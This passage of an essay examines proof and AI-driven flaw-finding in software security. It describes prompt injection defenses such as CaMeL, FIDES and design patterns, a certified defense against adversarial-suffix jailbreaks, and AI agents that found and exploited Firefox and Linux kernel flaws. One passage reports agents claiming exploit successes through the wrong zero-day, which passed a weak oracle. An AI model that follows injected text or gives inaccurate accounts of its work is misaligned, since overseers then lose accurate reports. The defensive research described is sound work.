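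The hidden text can change the address, but it can't add a step to the program, and the rule catches the wrong address. The protection doesn't depend on either model recognizing an attack, so rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker. CaMeL in effect restores the separation between instructions and data that protects databases from SQL injection. It does this outside the model, in ordinary code that a reviewer can read and check.

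On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Hidden text can still make the second model write a false summary, which no rule about data movement forbids. Information can also leak indirectly, for example if a secret determines how many web requests the program makes. Somebody has to write the rules, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything.

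Other groups took up the approach the same year. Microsoft researchers built FIDES, which labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is and blocks actions that the labels don't allow. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by researchers from several companies and universities, argued that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger an action with serious consequences. It described six ways to build such agents, all of which give up some flexibility.

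### Cheaper proofs

More designers could use proof if it took less work, and in 2026 AI greatly reduced that work in mathematics. In September Anthropic published a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of AI agents, working under one researcher, had written in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents wrote it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

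Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a much simpler program checks it. Klein and colleagues estimated that an independent checker for proofs like theirs would need only a few hundred lines of code. An unreliable AI is therefore better suited to writing proofs than to most programming.

Researchers are now using language models to prove theorems about software, and seL4's proofs are a common benchmark. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) and *PROMISE* (2026) both use them to prove theorems from the seL4 project, and *PROMISE* counts an attempt as a success only if the proof system can replay the finished proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) says these proofs are hard to automate because they depend on many specialized lemmas and there is little data to train models on.

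Such benchmarks use theorems that people have already stated. Writing a specification also takes immense human effort, as *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* acknowledges, and it still requires human judgment even with AI. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians agree on what it means. A specification for a web browser would be enormous, and if it failed to forbid some dangerous behavior, a proof checker would accept a browser that behaved that way. Easier proof may help most with maintenance, since agents could redo a proof after each change to a program whose specification people already trust.

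### What can anyone prove about an AI model?

Nobody knows how to write a mathematical specification for most of what people want from an AI model, such as never giving a harmful answer. Researchers have proved narrower properties, mainly of small models. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford checked neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers could state exactly which advice would be wrong in which situations.

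For larger models, researchers can state a property called certified robustness, which means that no change to a particular input, up to a specified size, will alter the model's answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed how to certify this for image classifiers. Their method adds random noise to many copies of a photo, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the photo shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of copies given each answer can't change much.

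If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer gets at least a share $p$ of the votes, no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal distribution exceeds with probability $1-p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of the votes, $R$ is about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

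A tester can't count every possible noisy copy, so he estimates $p$ from a random sample. The method turns a random test into a guarantee against an attacker, which the rule of three alone can't do. It works because the attacker can choose the photo but not the noise that the system then adds to it.

The guarantee covers only small changes, though, not larger ones such as a sticker on a road sign. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of the photos against any change of size up to 0.5. That is about a third of one of the 255 steps of brightness if the change is spread evenly over a photo of the usual size. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the photos harder to classify.

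A similar idea works for one type of jailbreak, in which the attacker adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed removing the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20, and running a filter on every version. The system refuses if the filter flags any of them. When the attacker added 20 tokens or fewer, one version is the original request, so the system is certain to refuse if the filter would have flagged that request by itself. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, and the filter is an AI model that can be wrong about what is harmful.

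## Can AI systems that search for flaws find them all?

Most software will never have a proof like seL4's, so its owners depend on finding and fixing flaws. Few expected to find them all. Browser makers, for example, settled for making attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. In April 2026 Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of Firefox, wrote that AI had changed this and that defenders would soon be able to find every flaw. If he is right, the case against testing is much weaker, because a search that can find every flaw and finds none would be as good as a proof.

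### Reading the code before testing it

A fuzzer generates inputs and checks whether any of them cause a problem, whereas the AI systems that Mozilla now uses to look for flaws in Firefox start from the source code. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, engineers assign each copy of the model one file of the browser. The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about how it could go wrong, then writes and runs a test that should trigger the problem. If the test doesn't trigger it, the model can revise or drop the hypothesis.

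Running a test to check a suspected flaw makes a big difference. When Mozilla earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for flaws only by reading code, they raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. A developer may need hours to refute a wrong report that took seconds to generate.

One of the flaws that Mozilla published closely resembles the one in FFmpeg. A table cell on a web page can span several rows, and Firefox limits the number that a page can set. But a page can set the number to zero, which means "all the remaining rows". If the table has more than 65,535 rows, the cell's row count no longer fits in the 16 bits that Firefox reserves for it. Fuzzers had missed this for years. A reader of the code who notices the 16 bits, the limit and the special meaning of zero can directly write a test that triggers the flaw.

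The model can also start by assuming an attacker whose abilities a fuzzer has trouble imitating. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few permissions, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the sandboxed process and another to get out of it. To look for the second kind, Mozilla lets the model rewrite the sandboxed part of Firefox as if an attacker already controlled it. One of the published reports describes how such an attacker could make the privileged part of the browser decode an image of the attacker's choice as wallpaper. This is dangerous only if the image decoder also has a flaw, so a crash detector would not have flagged it.

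When the model finds nothing, however, its search has the same weakness as any other test that finds no flaws. Either the flaws the model suspected don't exist or its tests missed them, and the search gives no evidence about flaws the model never considered.

### From 22 flaws to 271

Firefox was a hard target because its developers and outside researchers had fuzzed and reviewed it for many years. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched it for two weeks and found 22 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. Mozilla fixed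 423 security bugs from all sources that month, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Holley argued that attackers had held the advantage because people could find flaws that machines couldn't. A defender could run fuzzers on the whole browser but couldn't afford to have experts read all of it, while an attacker could pay experts to spend months looking for a single flaw. In his view, if a machine can find any flaw an expert can, the defender can afford to find it first.

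Holley reported that Mozilla, which has long studied the work of the best human researchers, had found no type of flaw, however complex, that they could find and Mythos Preview couldn't. He also said the model had found nothing that an elite researcher would have missed. He took this as a sign that future models won't uncover strange new kinds of flaw, because people design software like Firefox in modules that other people can understand. He concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders were entering a world where they could "finally find them all".

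Any one version of Firefox has a finite number of defects, but Holley's evidence doesn't settle whether anyone can find them all. He compared the types of flaw the model can find with the types human researchers can find, and a model can find some flaws of every type and still miss most of the flaws. The comparison also leaves out flaws that both people and the model overlook. Holley knew that the 271 flaws came from a first evaluation, and he wrote that the work wasn't finished.

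In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that AI tools for finding flaws favor defenders, provided they can patch the flaws and get the patches to users quickly. Two weeks later, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, to be comparable to Mythos. Defenders therefore couldn't count on having better tools than attackers, and their advantage depended on using the tools first.

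### What a stronger model found next

Firefox's developers kept searching with new models through the summer. On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model had found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. If 14 flaws were almost a fifth of the 2025 total, Mozilla fixed somewhere in the 70s that year, about as many as this one model found. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) adds that the model showed 30 known Firefox issues to be more severe than previously reported.

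Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, praised the model for finding these flaws even after several generations of AI models had helped to harden the browser. His praise is also evidence against reading Holley's claim too strongly. Mythos Preview could find every type of flaw Mozilla knew of, but half a year later the browser still had plenty of flaws to find.

Some of the 81 may not have existed in April, since Firefox had since gone from version 150 to version 159. If most were new, the earlier searches may have been nearly complete. But if most were already there in April, the earlier models had missed them, and a stronger model may find more.

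The totals of 271 and 81 don't separate flaws in old code from flaws in new code. Mozilla published 12 of the reports behind its spring fixes, a sample it called somewhat arbitrary. One flaw in the sample was 15 years old, another was 20, and fuzzers had missed the flaw in the table code for years. The spring searches clearly found old flaws, but 12 reports can't show what share of the total was old. Tracing each of the 81 flaws to the version that introduced it, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD, would show how many of them were old.

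Mozilla's public counts don't show a decline either. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) wrote on November 2 that many recent releases had included more security fixes, but they warned against relying on counts of CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. Mozilla used to group memory errors found by its own staff under one entry and now publishes a separate advisory for each, which raises the number of entries even if the number of flaws stays the same. The earlier grouping may explain why one reader of Schneier's blog found only three bugs credited to Claude in the notes for Firefox 150.

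Firefox also moved to a faster release schedule in September, which spreads the same number of fixes over more releases. Mozilla released versions 158 to 161 two weeks apart between October 13 and November 24, and each one fixed vulnerabilities, according to its list of advisories. To show whether the supply of undiscovered flaws is running out, Mozilla would have to publish the number found each month, counted the same way each time, with some measure of how hard its staff and their models had searched.

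### A thousand ways to take over a Linux machine

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a much larger search, which used the same model on the Linux kernel. The aim was to find flaws that let an ordinary user of a machine gain root access, which means complete control of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) sets out the steps:

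1. One group of AI agents picked the parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach and that matter for security. This left about 7% of more than 40 million lines of code.
2. A second group read that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. A third group tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724.
4. A fourth group tried to turn the most promising ones into attacks on a machine with the normal protections switched on. It produced 1,169 working exploits, which came from 948 different flaws.

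The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind.

The agents' reports still needed checking. In an early run, the agents reported 200 successes, but human reviewers found that in 20 of them the agent had reached root through a different zero-day from the one it was supposed to be testing. The test oracle had checked only whether the agent got root, so OpenAI added an independent check that each exploit uses the right flaw.

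OpenAI also gave the same system to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited 166 flaws, compared with GPT-6 Cyber's 948. Suppose the maintainers had tested the kernel with only the earlier model and fixed everything it found. If it could never exploit more than those 166 flaws, it would eventually have found nothing more to exploit, while at least 782 ways to take over the machine remained. These figures count only working exploits, so the earlier model may have noticed some of the 782 flaws without managing to use them.

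### Estimating what two searches missed

Comparing the results of two searches of the same code can give an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see how many have marks.

Suppose one search finds 200 flaws, another finds 100, and 50 are on both lists. The first search found half of the flaws on the second list. If the second list is a fair sample of all the flaws, the first search found half of those too, so there are about 400. In general, if the searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

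$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The two searches in the example have found 250 different flaws between them, so about 150 remain.

The estimate is right on average only if a flaw that one search finds is no easier than others for the other search. Usually it is easier. Let $p_i$ be the chance that either search finds flaw $i$, and suppose there are $N$ flaws. For large numbers of flaws, the estimate comes out close to

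$$\frac{\left(\sum_i p_i\right)^2}{\sum_i p_i^2} \le N$$

The overlap between two independent searches gives an accurate estimate of the total number of flaws only if every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each of which a search has a 90% chance of finding, and 900 hard ones, with a 10% chance each. Each search will find about 180 flaws, and about 90 will be on both lists. The estimated total is 180 × 180 / 90 = 360. Together the searches have found about 270 flaws, so the estimate implies that about 90 are left when the actual number is about 730.

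A flaw that neither search can find has $p_i = 0$ and adds nothing to either sum, so the estimate is the same whether there are ten such flaws or ten thousand. Knight and Leveson found the same difficulty when programs that separate teams had written for the same task failed on the same inputs.

AI systems that search for flaws probably miss many of the same ones. Kundu reports in *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports* that in the spring of 2026 the creator of Linux complained of "enormous duplication" among the reports, because different people were finding the same bugs with the same AI tools. The overlap mostly showed that people were using similar models. If the searches had been independent, it would have suggested that few bugs were left.

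The estimate can also be too high. If two teams divide the files between them, they will find no flaws in common, and the formula gives an infinite total.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws in OpenAI's Linux results were previously unknown, so other people already knew about the remaining 360. Help Net Security's figures match this. When OpenAI's staff finished checking, ten days after the run began, the maintainers had already patched 61 of the flaws, and people were publicly discussing another 299.

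That is an overlap of 38%, far higher than in the RAND study or between NOVA's findings and public records. The Linux kernel attracts far more searchers than most projects, and many of them now have AI tools. If the other searches were independent of OpenAI's, they had found about 38% of the flaws that OpenAI could exploit. But if they used similar models, they had probably found a smaller share of the flaws that OpenAI missed. The 38% alone is not enough to calculate a total, because the formula also requires the number of flaws that the others found in the same 7% of the code.

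The lists of flaws from the Firefox searches can't be compared for overlap, because Mozilla fixed what each model found before the next one looked. Another method works when flaws are fixed between searches, but it requires the searches to be equally thorough. If the first finds 200 flaws and the second finds 100 more, the second probably found half as many because half as many were left, which again suggests a total of 400. The Firefox counts don't meet that condition, since the rise from 22 to 271 happened because the second model was much better, and the 81 include only high-severity flaws. To get a usable estimate, Mozilla could give two very different searchers the same version of Firefox at the same time and compare their lists before fixing anything, though the result would still be a lower limit.

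### Thousands found, hundreds fixed

Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody has fixed it and users have installed the fix. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and Mozilla could ship the fixes to its own users. Many other projects depend on a few volunteers.

Project Glasswing, the Anthropic program that produced the FFmpeg finding, has published the most detailed figures on this question. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that about 50 partner organizations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 flaws. The number of serious flaws among them fell at every stage.

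| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated as high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic's staff | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The assessors had worked through only part of the list, so most of the drop reflects the time it takes to check and report a flaw. They found 90.6% of the flaws they assessed to be real, a good rate for automated reports. Anthropic said so few had patches partly because maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder makes it public, and many of those periods had just begun. It said it might also have overlooked some patches. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

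In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data", that almost none of the flaws had patches, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, though he didn't dispute that it was finding a lot of them.

Later figures support part of his suspicion. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger in September. The number of findings had grown to 26,153, but the ledger included only 2,736 of them. Of those, maintainers had fixed 202, Anthropic had withdrawn 245, two were duplicates, 191 hadn't gone to the maintainers yet, and 2,096 were waiting for a fix. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, which Garrity couldn't reconcile with the ledger's 202.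 Even 421 is only 1.6% of the findings. By then the 90 days had run out for everything Anthropic had reported by May, so that explanation no longer applied to those flaws.

Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 91% of its assessed findings were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison is too harsh, since withdrawn and duplicate findings are 9% of the ledger, which fits Anthropic's claim well. But they are 55% of the findings that have reached an outcome, and nobody knows how the 2,096 still waiting will turn out. If false reports get rejected faster than real flaws get fixed, the final share of withdrawn and duplicate findings will be between 9% and 55%.

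His evidence on severity is stronger. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on a huge number of devices. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a vulnerability.

Software makers in general have also struggled to keep up. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than twice the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in a single day in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos had found. Changes in counting such as Mozilla's explain some of the rise, but hardly all of it. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands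 of Linux kernel* cites Google figures from October, in which monthly disclosures had more than doubled since the start of the year and the number of exploited flaws had followed a similar trend.

Patching in a hurry has its own risks. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that links the outages to the rush to patch, but doesn't show that a patch caused each one. Torvalds had warned in the spring about trivial fixes that developers submit late in a release. He said each is unlikely to cause a problem, but the chance isn't zero. If one patch in 1,000 breaks something important, a company that installs 20 patches a month can expect a serious failure about every four years. A company that installs 600 a month can expect one about every seven weeks.

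Delays in patching have also become more dangerous. OpenAI's researchers warned that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on a system without the latest patches should be treated as having root access. The high overlap in Linux changes Rescorla's calculation about whether to announce a flaw. If criminals have a 38% chance of finding it on their own, as the overlap would suggest, an announcement is justified when secret attacks do only about 1.6 times as much damage as public ones. The true chance for criminals may be lower, because the people who found those 360 flaws were probably mostly defenders.

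There are signs that repair can catch up. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* reports that in November the maintainer of BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, told Torvalds that fixes were arriving faster than bug reports. Torvalds said this sounded lovely "if true" and that most other areas hadn't reached that point. Much of the work on the kernel at the time came from AI. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* adds that Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 bugs in June.

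People still have to review those fixes. Lorenzo Stoakes, who had a leading role in reviewing the kernel's memory code, is giving up several of his duties because about half of what he sees is poor AI output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. Tom's Hardware also reports, in *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel*, that the kernel's developers have begun to remove old hardware drivers that attract many security reports and have few users. Removing these drivers also removes any undiscovered flaws in them.

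### What "all" can mean

Suppose Mozilla runs GPT-6 Cyber on one version of Firefox until the model finds nothing new. If Mozilla fixes everything found, it has fixed all the flaws that this model, used in this way, can find in that version. An attacker with the same model or a weaker one would probably find no others, and most attackers have no better tool. The defender is therefore in a much stronger position than the one in Anderson's contest, where both sides searched at random.

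This protection lasts until somebody has a better searcher. That searcher may be a person with a new idea or a company's next model, as the Linux maintainers would have found if they had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects that within a few years frontier models will probably be able to discover the vulnerabilities in any given project. Even if they can, a clean search would not show that they had reached that point, because a search also comes back clean when the model misses every remaining flaw.

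Finding every flaw also requires the code to stop changing, which it rarely does. If developers add ten flaws a year, even a search that removes nine in ten of the existing flaws each year leaves about 11. Searching every change before release would work better, because most new flaws would never reach users. But unless that search catches every new flaw, some will remain for as long as developers keep changing the code. Unchanged code can also become unsafe when the software around it changes, as happened in OpenBSD and FFmpeg.

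Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests that developers can depend less on finding each flaw if they block a whole type of attack. Researchers had several times escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript code builds its objects. Mozilla froze the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser so that nobody could alter them, rather than keep fixing the escapes one at a time. In the logs of the AI searches, its engineers saw that the model had tried this route many times and failed. These failures are more convincing than a search that finds no flaws, because the engineers can explain why the attempts failed and why a better model should fail in the same way.

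Holley's argument depends on people being able to understand the code, and he warned in a footnote that they may not always be able to. As AI writes more of a program, the program's flaws could become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. He wanted people to still be able to understand critical software such as browsers and operating systems. James Anderson had wanted the same in 1972 for the trusted core of an Air Force computer.
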